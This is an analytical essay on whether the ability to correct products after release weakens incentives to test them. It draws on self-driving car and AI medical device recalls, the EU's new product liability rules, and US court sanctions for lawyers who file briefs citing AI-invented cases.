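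The case only partly fits the definition of moral hazard. Children and their families would bear the worst of a collision, and no update could reverse it. But Waymo had a strong interest in avoiding one, because it could lose public trust and permission to operate after a single serious accident. The weak point was that Waymo relied on its own assessment of the update while its cars kept encountering school buses. As with Microsoft's faulty patch, someone had to verify the correction too.

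Waymo restricted its service in two recalls the following year. In one, its cars could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. While working on a fix, Waymo tightened its limits on driving in bad weather and updated its maps, and every affected vehicle had these changes by 20 April 2026, according to NHTSA. In the other, its cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep going at speed. NHTSA recorded that Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had a fix.

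Restricting a product's use protects people while nobody knows whether the correction works. It also gives the company a reason to finish and test the correction, because it loses fares each day service is restricted. If the cars keep driving as before, more of the harm from delay falls on other people. The Austin school district had asked for such a restriction, but only for the hours when children were around the buses.

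Some software corrections satisfy the regulator. In June 2026, NHTSA closed an investigation into a loss of power steering in about 376,000 Teslas, after a recall in which Tesla issued a remote software fix (Quartz, 2026). Two months earlier, it closed another into a feature that lets owners move their cars remotely, after Tesla released updates to improve how the cars detected obstacles. The incidents in that investigation were infrequent and minor, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

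The steering fault had a specific technical cause, and errors with the remote feature did little damage. Autopilot's fault involved how millions of drivers behave, and Waymo's involved how a car interprets scenes that vary from street to street. An engineer can confirm that a voltage has returned to normal much more easily than that a car will wait for every school bus. Many AI errors resemble the Autopilot and Waymo faults, which is a reason to be cautious when a company announces that an update has fixed one.

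### Early recalls of medical AI

A faulty medical device can do harm without anyone noticing, for example by missing a tumour that a doctor would also have missed. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (JAMA Health Forum, 2025), Lee, Patel and colleagues examined the 950 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by November 2024.

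Sixty of the devices, or about 6%, had 182 recalls in total. The most common problem was a wrong diagnosis or measurement, which accounted for 109 of the recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of FDA authorisation. Most of the recalled devices had not gone through clinical trials. Under the FDA's usual route, a maker must show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and can often do so without testing the device on patients.

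These figures fit the suspicion that makers skip checks and let hospitals find the errors. Clinical validation, meaning evidence that a device works on real patients' cases, might have caught some of the faults before release. But the study found a correlation, and each part of it has other explanations.

If most AI devices lack clinical trials, most recalled ones will lack them too, even if trials make no difference. A better test is whether devices without validation were recalled more often than similar devices with it. Lee and colleagues found more recalls where validation was missing, but the two groups of devices may differ in other ways. Makers may be more likely to run trials for some kinds of device than for others, and a widely used device has more chances to fail and be reported.

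The makers' size is one such difference. Companies listed on the stock market made about 53% of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls, at least eight times as many per device as other companies. The researchers suggest that investors may have pushed listed companies to release devices too early. But these companies may also sell more units of each device and have better systems for collecting complaints, so a small company whose device is in three hospitals could have a worse product and no recalls.

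The early timing of the recalls is ambiguous as well. The FDA authorised many of these devices only recently, and a device that has been on sale for 18 months can't have been recalled in its third year, which raises the share of recalls that look early. A quick recall might also mean the maker tested too little before release, or that it watched its device closely afterwards.

A stronger test would follow devices of the same type and age, count recalls per unit in use, and compare makers that validated their devices with those that didn't. It would still miss faults that nobody found. A study of moral hazard would also need evidence beyond recall records to show that makers test less when recalls are easier or cheaper for them.

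### Liability that continues after the sale

European law has traditionally judged a product by its state when the maker put it on the market. This works for products that stay the same after sale, such as ladders, but not for those the maker can rewrite every week. Under the Product Liability Directive of 1985, a maker could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist at the time of sale, so it might avoid paying for a defect that a later update introduced.

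The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) closes this gap. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software that isn't supplied as part of a business. Liability is strict, so an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

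A maker's responsibility now lasts as long as its control over the product, and the directive defines control to include the ability to supply software updates. Within that period, the maker can't defend itself by saying that the product was sound when sold if the defect comes from:

- the product's software, including an update or upgrade
- the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe
- a connected digital service, such as the traffic data a navigation system depends on
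- a substantial change to the product.

The ability to patch a product therefore creates a legal risk as well as a saving. A company that releases an AI system early and plans to fix it later is liable for injuries caused by defects in the original software or the patch, or by its failure to supply a patch needed for safety. If a rule like this had applied to the school bus fault, Waymo could not have defended itself by pointing to the state of its software when each car entered service.

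A quick fix reduces the number of future injuries but does not reduce the maker's liability for those that have already happened. In Chen and Hua's model, this is close to full liability for the kinds of harm the directive covers. Their substitution effect still applies, so some makers might correct more and test less. A maker that fixes its product before anyone is hurt owes nothing under the directive, even if it never tested the product. That is acceptable when early correction prevents the harm, but some makers will have avoided harm only by luck.

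The directive also addresses the fear that a correction will be treated as an admission that the product was defective. A product is not defective merely because its maker later released a better version or an update. However, courts must take a recall into account when they decide whether a product was defective. Ben-Shahar's worry therefore still applies to recalls, and a maker may prefer to describe a safety fix as an ordinary update. NHTSA's questions to Tesla suggest that this can happen.

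Customers who ignore a fix may lose some protection. The maker isn't liable for damage caused by the lack of an update if it supplied the update and the owner didn't install it. If the product was defective from the start, a court can reduce or refuse compensation to an owner who was partly at fault for the damage, which resembles Hua's compromise between full liability and none. But a cyclist hit by that owner's unpatched car can still claim in full from the maker, because the directive doesn't let a maker pay less when someone else also contributed to the damage. The maker therefore has a reason to get customers to install its patches, which many organisations running Apache were slow to do.

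Many AI errors fall outside these rules. The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to people's property, unless they use it only for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use for work at all. It does not cover purely financial losses. Someone whose AI system miscalculates their taxes, or who quits a job on a flattering chatbot's advice, would need another legal basis for a claim, such as a contract or negligence law. The new rules barely change the maker's incentive to check for such errors.

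## The 21-day right to withdraw a US court filing

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure makes lawyers in US federal courts answer for what they sign. Since 1993, it has also given them 21 days to withdraw or correct a bad filing before an opponent can ask the judge to punish them for it. A lawyer who does so avoids sanctions under this "safe harbor". Its drafters were thinking of weak legal claims, but it also covers briefs that cite court cases an AI system invented.

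### What a signature certifies

At least one lawyer must sign every pleading, written motion and similar paper, or the party must sign if it has no lawyer. By filing the paper, the signer certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that:

- it has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay
- its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a nonfrivolous argument for changing the law
- its factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after further investigation
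- its denials of the other side's claims have a similar basis.

Citing an invented case breaks the second promise. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) recounts that the judge in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first federal case about AI inventions in a legal filing, held that a fake opinion is not existing law. When an opponent asks for sanctions, the test is whether a reasonable lawyer would have looked the case up, even if the lawyer who cited it sincerely believed it was real. Rule 11 therefore already requires verification, and the dispute is about what should happen to lawyers who skip it.

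Under the original 1938 rule, judges needed proof of bad faith to impose sanctions and rarely punished anyone. In 1983, the Supreme Court replaced bad faith with the reasonableness test and made sanctions compulsory. These could include paying the opponent's legal fees. Lawyers then used sanctions motions to attack their opponents, and courts had to hear disputes about lawyers' conduct as well as the original lawsuits. *Hindsight, Regret, and Safe Harbors in Rule 11 Litigation* (Yablon, 2004) cites a survey in which 19.3% of practising lawyers said the rule had deterred them within the past year from filing a claim or defence they believed had merit.

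### How the 21 days work

The 1993 amendment made sanctions optional and added the safe harbor. An opponent who finds a fault must deliver a separate motion describing it to the lawyer, without filing it in court. The lawyer then has 21 days, unless the judge sets a different period, to withdraw or correct the filing. If the lawyer does so, the opponent can't file the motion. An informal letter or email doesn't start the 21-day period.

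The amendment also limited sanctions to what is enough to deter the lawyer and others from doing the same thing. Fines normally go to the court, and a judge can award legal fees to an opponent only if the opponent wins a sanctions motion. An opponent whose motion leads the lawyer to withdraw the filing therefore recovers nothing for the time spent finding the fault and writing the motion.

The committee that drafted the amendment expected it to reduce sanctions motions. It also noticed that the old rule could discourage correction, because a party that dropped a doubtful claim might seem to be admitting a violation. Ben-Shahar described the same fear among manufacturers considering a recall.

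Justice Antonin Scalia dissented when the Supreme Court sent the amendment to Congress. He called the new rule "toothless" and predicted that people would file reckless and harassing papers, "secure in the knowledge that they have nothing to lose", because they could withdraw the papers if anyone objected. He was predicting moral hazard, with filers leaving their opponents to find the faults. Some members of Congress tried to abolish the safe harbor in 1995 but failed, although Congress did introduce compulsory sanctions without a safe harbor for securities lawsuits.

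### Whether Scalia was right

Sanctions disputes became much rarer after the amendment. Yablon searched for federal trial court decisions that mentioned sanctions near the words "Rule 11" and found 547 from 1992, 387 from 1994 and 251 from 2002. Some of these decisions only mentioned the rule in passing, but that was true both before and after the amendment, so the decline is probably real.

Fewer disputes could mean that lawyers filed fewer baseless papers or that opponents stopped complaining about them. The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, surveyed judges and lawyers soon after the amendment. According to Yablon, most judges thought groundless lawsuits were no more of a problem than before, and most judges and lawyers opposed returning to the old rule. The survey gathered impressions rather than counting baseless filings, but judges would probably have noticed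 the large increase in careless filings that Scalia expected.

Yablon credits part of this success to timing. Before 1993, about half of all sanctions motions came during or after a ruling on the merits. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, so a judge who had just rejected a claim could easily conclude that it had never had a chance. Lawyers now have to start the process earlier, while the other side still has something to withdraw. However, this advantage hardly applies to invented citations, because hindsight doesn't distort a judge's view of whether a cited case exists.

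Yablon also asks who would file a baseless claim and then agree to withdraw it. People who know their claim is worthless but hope for a settlement, and people who sue to make a point, have little reason to withdraw. "Slackers", who didn't investigate properly, will withdraw when someone shows them the problem. "Gamblers" file long shots and drop the ones that go badly. Yablon concludes that only gamblers gain a concrete advantage from the safe harbor, because it makes their strategy cheaper.

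A lawyer who doesn't realise that an AI-written brief needs checking is a slacker, while one who knows the risk but files unchecked briefs, planning to replace any that draw a complaint, is a gambler. Lawyers had little opportunity to gamble on invented cases before AI. Gunder (2024) points out in *Rule 11 Is No Match for Generative AI* that they had grown used to legal databases that never returned a fictitious case. The experience of the 1990s is therefore reassuring about weak lawsuits, but less informative about unchecked AI text.

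### The proposal to end the safe harbor for invented cases

Rodriguez wants to remove the 21-day wait when a filing cites legal authorities that don't exist. Under the proposed text, an opponent could file a sanctions motion immediately, with a sworn statement describing the search for the authorities. Withdrawing the filing would no longer prevent a sanction, but the judge could consider the withdrawal when choosing one. The text doesn't mention AI, so nobody would have to prove which tool had produced the citation.

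Rodriguez illustrates the problem with two imaginary lawyers. Hal files a brief with non-existent citations, and Hillary, the opposing lawyer, spends time discovering this and tells him. According to Rodriguez, she can't inform the court during the 21 days, and if Hal withdraws the citations, she has no legal reason to raise the matter. She may still have an ethical duty to report him. Hal has suffered no penalty, so he doesn't change how he works and files another brief with fake cases. Hillary then has to decide whether to repeat the procedure.

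The story shows how correction without penalty can fail to teach anyone to check, but it probably overstates how far the rule silences Hillary. Rule 11 stops her from filing a sanctions motion, but its text doesn't forbid her from writing in her next brief that Hal's cases do not exist. Rodriguez accepts that Hillary could do this, though she would lose the chance to recover her costs. One Texas judge has said the court expects all parties to alert it to such errors.

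Once the judge knows about the fake cases, the safe harbor no longer protects Hal. A judge can order a lawyer to explain why a filing did not violate Rule 11, and withdrawing the filing after that order does not shield the lawyer from sanctions. The court raised the matter itself in all 50 cases that Rodriguez tabulates. The safe harbor didn't protect those lawyers, so ending it would have made little difference to them.

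But the table can't show how often lawyers use the safe harbor successfully. If Hal withdraws his brief on day 20 and Hillary says nothing, no judge writes a decision and the case never appears in a list like Rodriguez's. There could be very few such withdrawals or thousands. To find out, someone would have to survey lawyers about the unfiled motions they have sent and received.

### What ending it could cost

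Rodriguez answers the objection that harsher rules discourage bold arguments by saying that representing a client with zeal doesn't require citing fake law. This is convincing for cases that do not exist, because a lawyer who wants to change the law can say so openly without inventing a precedent. The lawyers in *Mata* cited fake cases and so deprived their client of a chance to make a real argument on a question the appeals court had not settled.

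The objection is stronger if the exception covers more than invented cases. Rodriguez's proposed text refers only to "non-existent legal authorities", but an accompanying note says it also covers fictitious quotations and "other false representations of law". Lawyers often disagree in good faith about what a real case means. If an opponent could call any disputed reading a false representation and immediately ask for sanctions, the tactical motions of the 1980s might return. Limiting the exception to invented cases and quotations, which anyone can check by looking them up, would avoid most of this danger.

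Another objection is that the safe harbor lets the two sides resolve honest mistakes quickly and without a hearing. Suppose a lawyer cites one fake case among thirty real ones, and the opponent notices before the judge has read the brief. The lawyer can file a corrected version within a day. If withdrawal no longer guaranteed protection from sanctions, the lawyer might defend the citation instead, and the judge would have to spend time on a dispute the two sides could have resolved themselves. Allowing judges to reduce sanctions when a lawyer withdraws a filing lowers this risk, but a lawyer can't rely on a judge's discretion as confidently as on a rule.

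The argument for cheap settlement also depends on the correction arriving before the fake case does any harm. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, the retired judge handling part of the dispute found the authorities in a brief persuasive, or at least intriguing, and didn't learn that some were fake until he looked them up. He had nearly relied on them in an order. Withdrawing a brief on the last of the 21 days doesn't recover the time a judge has already spent reading it.

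### Making the careless side pay

Rodriguez also proposes letting judges award legal costs to the other side whenever they find a violation, even if the judge raised the matter. Some judges already do this, although the current rule allows such awards only on an opponent's motion. These awards can be much larger than the usual fines, which ranged from $250 to $7,500 in the cases Rodriguez discusses. One lawyer who used AI carelessly in four related cases had to pay $85,567.75 towards the other side's fees and costs.

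To see what a costs award might do, suppose 10% of unchecked AI-written briefs contain an invented case, and a check that catches all of them takes $300 of the lawyer's time. The opponent notices half of the invented cases and spends $3,000 on research and drafting for each, and the lawyer then spends $600 on a corrected brief. Each invented case that nobody notices costs the opponent $10,000 on average, because it may influence the judge.

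If withdrawal is free, skipping the check costs the lawyer an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × $600 = $30 per brief, so the lawyer saves $270 by not checking. Skipping it costs everyone combined an average of 0.1 × (0.5 × $3,600 + 0.5 × $10,000) = $680, so the lawyer ought to check but has a financial incentive not to, which is the kind of moral hazard Scalia predicted.

If the lawyer also has to pay the opponent's $3,000, the average cost of skipping the check rises to $180. That is still less than the $300 cost of checking, because the lawyer pays nothing for errors that nobody finds. An additional $2,400 fine would bring the average to $300 and make checking worthwhile.

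A costs award could also improve detection, because opponents who expect repayment have more reason to look up every citation. If they found 90% of the invented cases instead of half, skipping the check would cost the lawyer an average of 0.1 × 0.9 × $3,600 = $324, and the lawyer would check even without a fine. Some opponents might do unnecessary work at the other side's expense, so judges would have to refuse payment for it.

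These figures leave out embarrassment and damage to a lawyer's reputation, which may matter more than the money. Given the figures, one compromise would be to keep the safe harbor from fines but require a lawyer who withdraws an invented case within 21 days to repay what it reasonably cost the opponent to find it. Honest mistakes would remain fairly cheap to settle, and a lawyer who relied on withdrawal instead of checking would at least pay for the mistakes that opponents found.

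### When the judge acts unprompted

The federal appeals courts disagree about how bad a lawyer's conduct must be before a judge can punish it without a request from the other side. The disagreement comes from a comment by the drafters of the 1993 amendment, who wrote that judges would ordinarily act on their own only in situations "akin to a contempt of court", meaning something like defying or obstructing the court.

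| Standard when the judge acts unprompted | Where it applies | What it means for a lawyer who honestly believed in an invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Objective reasonableness | First, Third, Fifth, Sixth and Tenth Circuits | The judge can impose a sanction if a reasonable lawyer would have checked |
| Conduct akin to contempt | Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits | The judge needs more than an ordinary lapse |
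| Subjective bad faith | Second Circuit, which includes New York | The judge can't impose a sanction under Rule 11 |

The middle standard can protect lawyers whose work was merely poor. Judge Edenfield (2003), writing for the Eleventh Circuit, overturned a sanction against a party that had filed unnecessary motions, one of them frivolous, just before trial. But judges in the Ninth and Eleventh Circuits have still punished lawyers for citing invented cases.

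The Second Circuit has the most lenient standard for sanctions that a judge initiates. In *In re Pennie & Edmonds LLP* (2003), a law firm had let a client submit a false statement in a trademark dispute. The trial judge accepted that the firm had acted in good faith but sanctioned it anyway, and the Second Circuit overturned the sanction. It reasoned that the safe harbor lets lawyers withdraw a document after an opponent's motion but not after a judge's order, so the judge should have to meet a higher standard. It also feared that lawyers would otherwise hold back legitimate material in case a judge later found it unreasonable.

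Judge Underhill disagreed with the majority, reading the comment about contempt as a prediction of when judges would act rather than a limit on when they could. He also noted that the drafters had deliberately abandoned the bad-faith test in 1983 and hadn't brought it back in 1993. Rodriguez agrees and proposes applying the reasonableness test regardless of who raises the matter.

The bad-faith test decided the outcome in *United States v. Cohen* (2024). Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, gave his own lawyer, David Schwartz, three cases that turned out not to exist. Schwartz cited them in a motion without checking them because he thought they came from another lawyer, whom he trusted. The judge found at most "extreme carelessness" and concluded that the Second Circuit's standard ruled out a sanction.

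Schwartz's mistake is the kind that a duty to check should prevent. He did not mean to deceive anyone, and looking up three cases would have revealed the problem. A test based only on honesty gives a lawyer in his position no reason to look. It does give a lawyer a reason to admit the mistake quickly, because lying about it can supply the missing proof of bad faith. In *Mata*, the judge sanctioned the lawyers, who had kept defending their fake cases after learning that they might not be real. Judges also imposed sanctions in six of the eight Second Circuit cases in Rodriguez's table, so the test gives lawyers only limited protection.

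Still, a careless but honest lawyer in New York can avoid a Rule 11 sanction by withdrawing the filing if the opponent complains first, or by showing good faith if the judge acts first. Scalia's warning that people would have nothing to lose comes closest to the truth here. In a circuit that applies the reasonableness test, the lawyer can avoid a sanction only by withdrawing the filing before the judge notices the fake case.

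Rodriguez would take away both protections at once for invented cases, which raises the Second Circuit's concern about fairness. A judge could meet much of that concern when deciding the penalty, by finding that a lawyer such as Schwartz had violated the rule but imposing a small fine or only a reprimand because he had been honest. Later lawyers would learn that they had to check, and those who admitted their mistakes would still be treated better than those who lied.

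### Certifying that someone checked

After the first embarrassing cases in 2023, some judges tried to prevent mistakes before filing. Their standing orders, which apply to every case before a particular judge, required lawyers to disclose their use of AI or certify that they had checked its output. Gunder argues that the weaknesses of Rule 11 probably encouraged these orders. In 2024, Gunder expected courts to be generally unable to use the rule against lawyers who had relied on AI negligently. Judges have since used it against such lawyers dozens of times, so the case for separate certificates is weaker than it looked then.

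A certificate mostly repeats what the lawyer's signature already promises. Someone who signs a brief without reading the cases can sign a second statement just as easily. The certificate may still help as a reminder, particularly for lawyers who don't know that AI systems invent cases, but the evidence on general warnings gives little reason to expect a large effect.

Certificates could do more in the Second Circuit. A lawyer who forgets to check may be acting in good faith, but one who signs a statement that "I have looked up every case cited here" without doing so has knowingly lied to the court. Under such a requirement, Schwartz would have had to look up Cohen's three cases, ask someone else to sign, or lie. A certificate that only disclosed whether he had used AI would not have helped, because he didn't know where the cases came from.

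Standing orders also create work for careful lawyers, because judges set different requirements and a lawyer with cases in several courts has to track them all. Gunder warns that carelessly worded orders can cause problems, and that bans or disclosure requirements can make courts seem hostile to AI. It can also be hard to say what counts as AI when ordinary legal databases include it. In *Flowz Digital v. Dalal*, a lawyer who had cited a fake case said he had trusted the AI tool of LexisNexis, a legal research company. The judge replied that good-faith use of a reputable tool was no excuse.

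Gunder suggests that courts tell lawyers they may use AI as long as they meet their Rule 11 duties, and that any such requirement be adopted for a whole court instead of judge by judge. Rodriguez would go further and have the national rules committee explain what a reasonable inquiry involves. Lawyers would have to confirm that each authority exists and supports the point it is cited for, and review the AI's arguments for logic and merit. They could not delegate this duty to a colleague or a machine. A national explanation would avoid rules that vary by judge or court, and the ban on delegation would cover cases like Schwartz's.

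A more demanding order could require a link to each cited case in a recognised database. The lawyer would then have to find the case before filing, and the opponent and the judge could check it with a click, so a fake would be more likely to be caught. Requiring copies of the cases would be less reliable. When the judge in *Mata* asked for copies, the lawyers supplied excerpts of invented opinions that carried the names of real judges.

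Judges can also require certificates only from lawyers who have already failed to check their filings. In *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research* (2025), the court found 28 false or misleading citations in eleven filings. It ordered the plaintiff's side to refile the defective papers with a certificate that they met the court's AI guidelines. The lawyer who had signed them could stay on the case only if he personally verified all his future filings.

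## How judges treat lawyers who correct invented citations

Once a judge has noticed an invented citation, the lawyer who filed it can no longer rely on the 21-day safe harbor. The judge decides the outcome, which can range from a warning to a suspension and depends heavily on what the lawyer did after the error was discovered.

### Lawyers who admitted the mistake

Green Building Initiative, a non-profit in Oregon, won an early motion in a trademark lawsuit and asked a federal judge for $29,061.50 in legal fees. Its lawyers cited two cases to show that federal courts award such fees immediately. In *Opinion and Order Denying Plaintiff's Motion for Interim Attorney's Fees*, Judge Simon (2025) found that one was "totally fake" and that the other had the name of a real state case that did not address the question. He ordered the organisation and its lawyers to explain why he should not sanction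 them and propose a suitable penalty.

Two weeks later, the lawyers admitted the violation in *Response to Order to Show Cause by Plaintiff and Plaintiff's Counsel* (Larsen, Bernstein and Speiss, 2025). They said an associate had pasted parts of the draft into Microsoft Copilot to improve the writing and had not noticed that it added two cases. The firm's policy required lawyers to use only approved AI tools, tell their supervisors when they used one, and confirm the output. The associate had apparently broken all of these rules. The firm promised to write off its fees for the brief, repay any costs the fake cases had caused the other side and, with the associate, give $5,000 to charity, whether or not the judge ordered it. Two days later, Simon (2025), in *Order Resolving Order to Show Cause*, accepted these steps and imposed no formal sanction.

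The federal appeals court in Chicago was just as lenient with a lawyer who explained much less. Her opening brief in *Dec v. Mullin* (Brennan, 2026), an immigration appeal, cited two nonexistent cases and contained an invented quotation. When the judges asked about them at the hearing, she could not explain them, denied using AI and apologised only when pressed. She later wrote that she had presumably copied the passage from another brief, which she could not find. The court publicly admonished her but imposed no other penalty. The judges thought her apology was sincere and her denial plausible, partly because the errors were few and mainly supported a point nobody disputed. Her correction was not prompt, so the court may have been lenient as much because the errors were harmless as because she apologised.

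Both of these lawyers admitted their mistakes only after a judge had found them, but a lawyer in a Delaware patent case found his own. He had used an AI tool to draft a brief and missed a page when editing it, so the brief proposed meanings for patent terms that contradicted his client's position. He told his opponents, and the two sides then told the court. Choe-Groves (2026), in *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc*, imposed no sanction because he had disclosed the errors quickly, taken full responsibility, and not cited invented cases. But his opponents had already written a response to the mistaken arguments, which they then had to strike, and the judge did not order him to pay for that work.

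Lawyers who admit to invented citations can still face serious penalties. Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), a list of 19 American cases compiled by a legal AI company, includes two examples. In *United States v. Farris*, a court-appointed lawyer promptly admitted that his AI-drafted briefs contained three invented quotations and misstated two real cases. The appeals court gave him credit for this but still refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, eight of the nine cases cited did not exist. The judge appreciated the lawyer's honesty and quick withdrawal of the motions, but fined him $3,000 and removed him from the case. A lawyer who discovers a fake case can't be sure that admitting it will bring leniency, which weakens the incentive to admit it.

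### Evasions and cosmetic corrections

In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 over a brief in an appeal against a colleague's sanction. A trial judge had punished the colleague for suing without properly investigating the client's claims. The appeals judges listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious errors in the brief and asked the lawyer how she had verified it.

In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, the lawyer replied that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". Chief Judge Elrod (2026) writes that the court searched the case summaries on the legal websites the lawyer named and found none of the quotations. The lawyer admitted using AI only when the judges asked her directly, and they did not believe her claim that it had merely helped to organise her arguments and shorten paragraphs. Elrod wrote that the court would probably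 have imposed a lesser sanction if the lawyer had accepted responsibility.

Leniency had already failed with this lawyer. In June 2025, a Texas judge found that she had acted recklessly in another case but did not fine her, trusting that she had learned the importance of diligence and candour. She filed the brief with the invented quotations about three months later.

In the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*, a lawyer corrected a brief within a day and made his position worse. The other side had told the court that the brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. According to Will (2026), the lawyer admitted that he had used AI to revise the text and had not verified the citations, and he attributed the oversight to a paralegal's review. His corrected brief removed the quotation marks around false statements of law but kept the statements. He then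 complained that his opponents should have discussed the errors with him before telling the court, and accused them of seeking a "litigation advantage".

Will answered that there is nothing to negotiate when a lawyer has given a court false citations. In July 2026, she ordered the lawyer and his firm to show why she should not sanction them. He had to explain, among other things, why he had deleted the quotation marks but kept the flawed propositions. She had not yet decided on a penalty.

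A lawyer can delete the quotation marks around an invented quotation in minutes, but has to read the case to find out whether it supports the argument. Properly correcting an AI-written brief therefore requires the work the lawyer skipped before filing, now done while the judge and the opposing side wait.

A federal judge in Oregon punished a similar cosmetic correction much more heavily in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over a winery. The plaintiffs' lawyers had cited 15 fake cases and eight fabricated quotations in three briefs. When the fakes came to light, the lawyers gave no explanation and offered only to file a notice of errors if the other side asked for sanctions, as NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* recounts. Their amended briefs left out the fakes but kept the legal claims the fakes had supported. The judge called this a "coverup", struck the briefs and dismissed the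 plaintiffs' claims for good, partly because one of the plaintiffs may have helped produce the fakes.

Withdrawing a filing may not end the matter either. In *Support Community, Inc. v. MPH International LLC* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a software company's lawyer filed a motion asking the judge to decide the case without a trial. The motion contained roughly a dozen AI-generated citation errors. After the opposing lawyer pointed out errors, the company asked to withdraw the motion. Judge White allowed this only in part, requiring the company to refile the motion without the fake cases and without adding anything in their place.

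White reasoned that a complete withdrawal would have been unfair, because each side could file only one such motion and the company could have started again after seeing its opponent's answer. A correction can give the careless side an advantage unless the judge limits what that side may change. White also ordered the lawyer to report himself to the state bar and to pay the other side for work it had done since filing its answer. Law360's *Atty Fights Uphill To Nix Sanctions For Motion With AI Errors* (2025) reports that the lawyer had argued against having to report himself, saying he had had COVID and such mistakes were becoming common.

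### Oregon's price for each error

Most judges choose a penalty case by case, but Oregon's Court of Appeals has set standard fines. In *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC*, Lagesen (2025) fined a lawyer $500 per invented citation and $1,000 per invented quotation or statement of law. The brief cited two invented cases and contained one invented statement of law, so the fine was $2,000. The lawyer had apologised without clearly explaining what had happened, and Lagesen saw little reason to think he would behave differently without a sanction. She based the amounts on other courts' decisions and considered them reasonable for what seemed to be a first offence.

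In March 2026, the court applied these rates to William Ghiorso, a Salem lawyer whose brief contained at least 15 false citations and nine false quotations. The total was $16,500, with $7,500 for the citations and $9,000 for the quotations, not counting the real cases he had described inaccurately. The court capped the fine at $10,000.

The judges gave three reasons for capping Ghiorso's fine: he had adopted new checking procedures, he had given a detailed explanation, and he had submitted that explanation before the court announced its rates in *Ringo*. Some reports attribute the cap only to the new procedures. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$10K Fine for Lawyer Who Filed Brief Apparently Containing Many Hallucinations* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. Later lawyers can't use the timing as an excuse, so they may get a smaller reduction.

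The opposing lawyer emailed Ghiorso about the fake cases in April 2025 and mentioned them in a footnote two weeks later, but he did nothing to correct the brief for seven months, until the judges questioned him in person. He said his staff had copied the citations from a web page that looked like genuine legal analysis, and that nobody had looked them up in a legal database. He added that Google's AI search would confirm many of the fake cases as real, so asking one AI system to check another's citations may only repeat the error.

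The Oregon rates also make it easier to compare penalties in other courts. The table applies them to the errors in five cases.

| Case | What the lawyer did | Fine at Oregon's rates | Actual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Green Building* | Admitted everything when the judge asked | $1,000 | No sanction, but the firm and the associate offered a $5,000 donation and other repayments |
| *Dec* | Apologised when pressed | $2,000 | Public admonishment |
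| Ghiorso's case | Ignored a warning for seven months, then explained | $16,500 | $10,000 fine |
| *Fletcher* | Gave misleading answers | At least $16,000 | $2,500 fine |
| *Couvrette* | Deleted the fakes but kept the arguments | $15,500 | $15,500 fine, $94,704.38 in the other side's fees, claims dismissed |

Lawyers who cooperated generally did better, but the court seems to have mattered too. The lawyer in *Fletcher* paid a quarter of Ghiorso's fine for a similar number of errors, even though the judges found her explanations misleading. In *Green Building*, the lawyers avoided a sanction by offering to pay much more than Oregon's rates would have required.

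Whether these fines make checking worthwhile depends on how many false citations a brief contains. In the earlier example of court filings, a check takes $300 of the lawyer's time, while a lawyer who never checks is caught in 5% of briefs and spends $600 on a corrected version each time. With a $500 fine for one false citation, not checking costs an average of 0.05 × $1,100 = $55 per brief, far less than $300. At $500 per false citation, checking is cheaper only if briefs contain at least 11 of them. For a brief as bad as Ghiorso's, checking is cheaper even with the fine capped at $10,000, because not checking costs an average of 0.05 × $10,600 = $530.

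ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* (2026) suggests that law firms count the citations and quotations in an AI-written brief and compare the fine if all of them were fake with the cost of checking them. This overstates the firm's financial benefit from checking, because most of the citations may be real and any fakes may go unnoticed. The fines alone give lawyers little financial reason to look for one or two fakes, even though those could mislead a judge.

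### Who pays for finding the errors

Opponents often find the invented citations, and judges increasingly order the careless lawyer to pay them for that work. In *Williams v. Honl*, six of the nine cases in an Oregon lawyer's brief did not contain the quotations or support the legal claims she attributed to them. After reading her opponent's answer, she asked to replace the brief, saying that the new version corrected "the legal standard and citations". She did not mention AI until the court demanded an explanation.

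Lagesen (2026), in *Williams v. Honl*, ordered the lawyer's side to pay $8,044.25 for about 23 hours of the other side's work. Most of that time went into answering a brief that the court then struck. The opponent explained that invented quotations create extra work because a lawyer has to search for them, reread the cases and confirm what the law is. The award shifts this cost to the person who could have prevented it. Lagesen added no fine for the court's time because the award was already large and she did not expect the lawyer to do it again.

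The judge in *Support Community* set a larger award, $25,000, in February 2026, according to Law360's *Support Community, Inc. v. MPH International LLC*. In an Arizona employment case, *Montes v. Suns Legacy Partners*, lawyers blamed a law clerk for filing the wrong version of a brief. The judge ordered them and their firms to pay for the time the other side had spent identifying the fake citations and asking for sanctions, according to Barago's *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* (2026).

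Courts may refuse to award legal fees to opponents who did not discover the fabrications themselves. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 after finding that 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. The court considered the appeal frivolous but refused to award the other side its legal fees, because that side's lawyers had not reported the fakes and seemed to have learned of them only from the court. In April 2026, a New York judge refused fees to a party that raised the issue after others had exposed the fake cases, because nothing showed that its lawyers had spent time on them.

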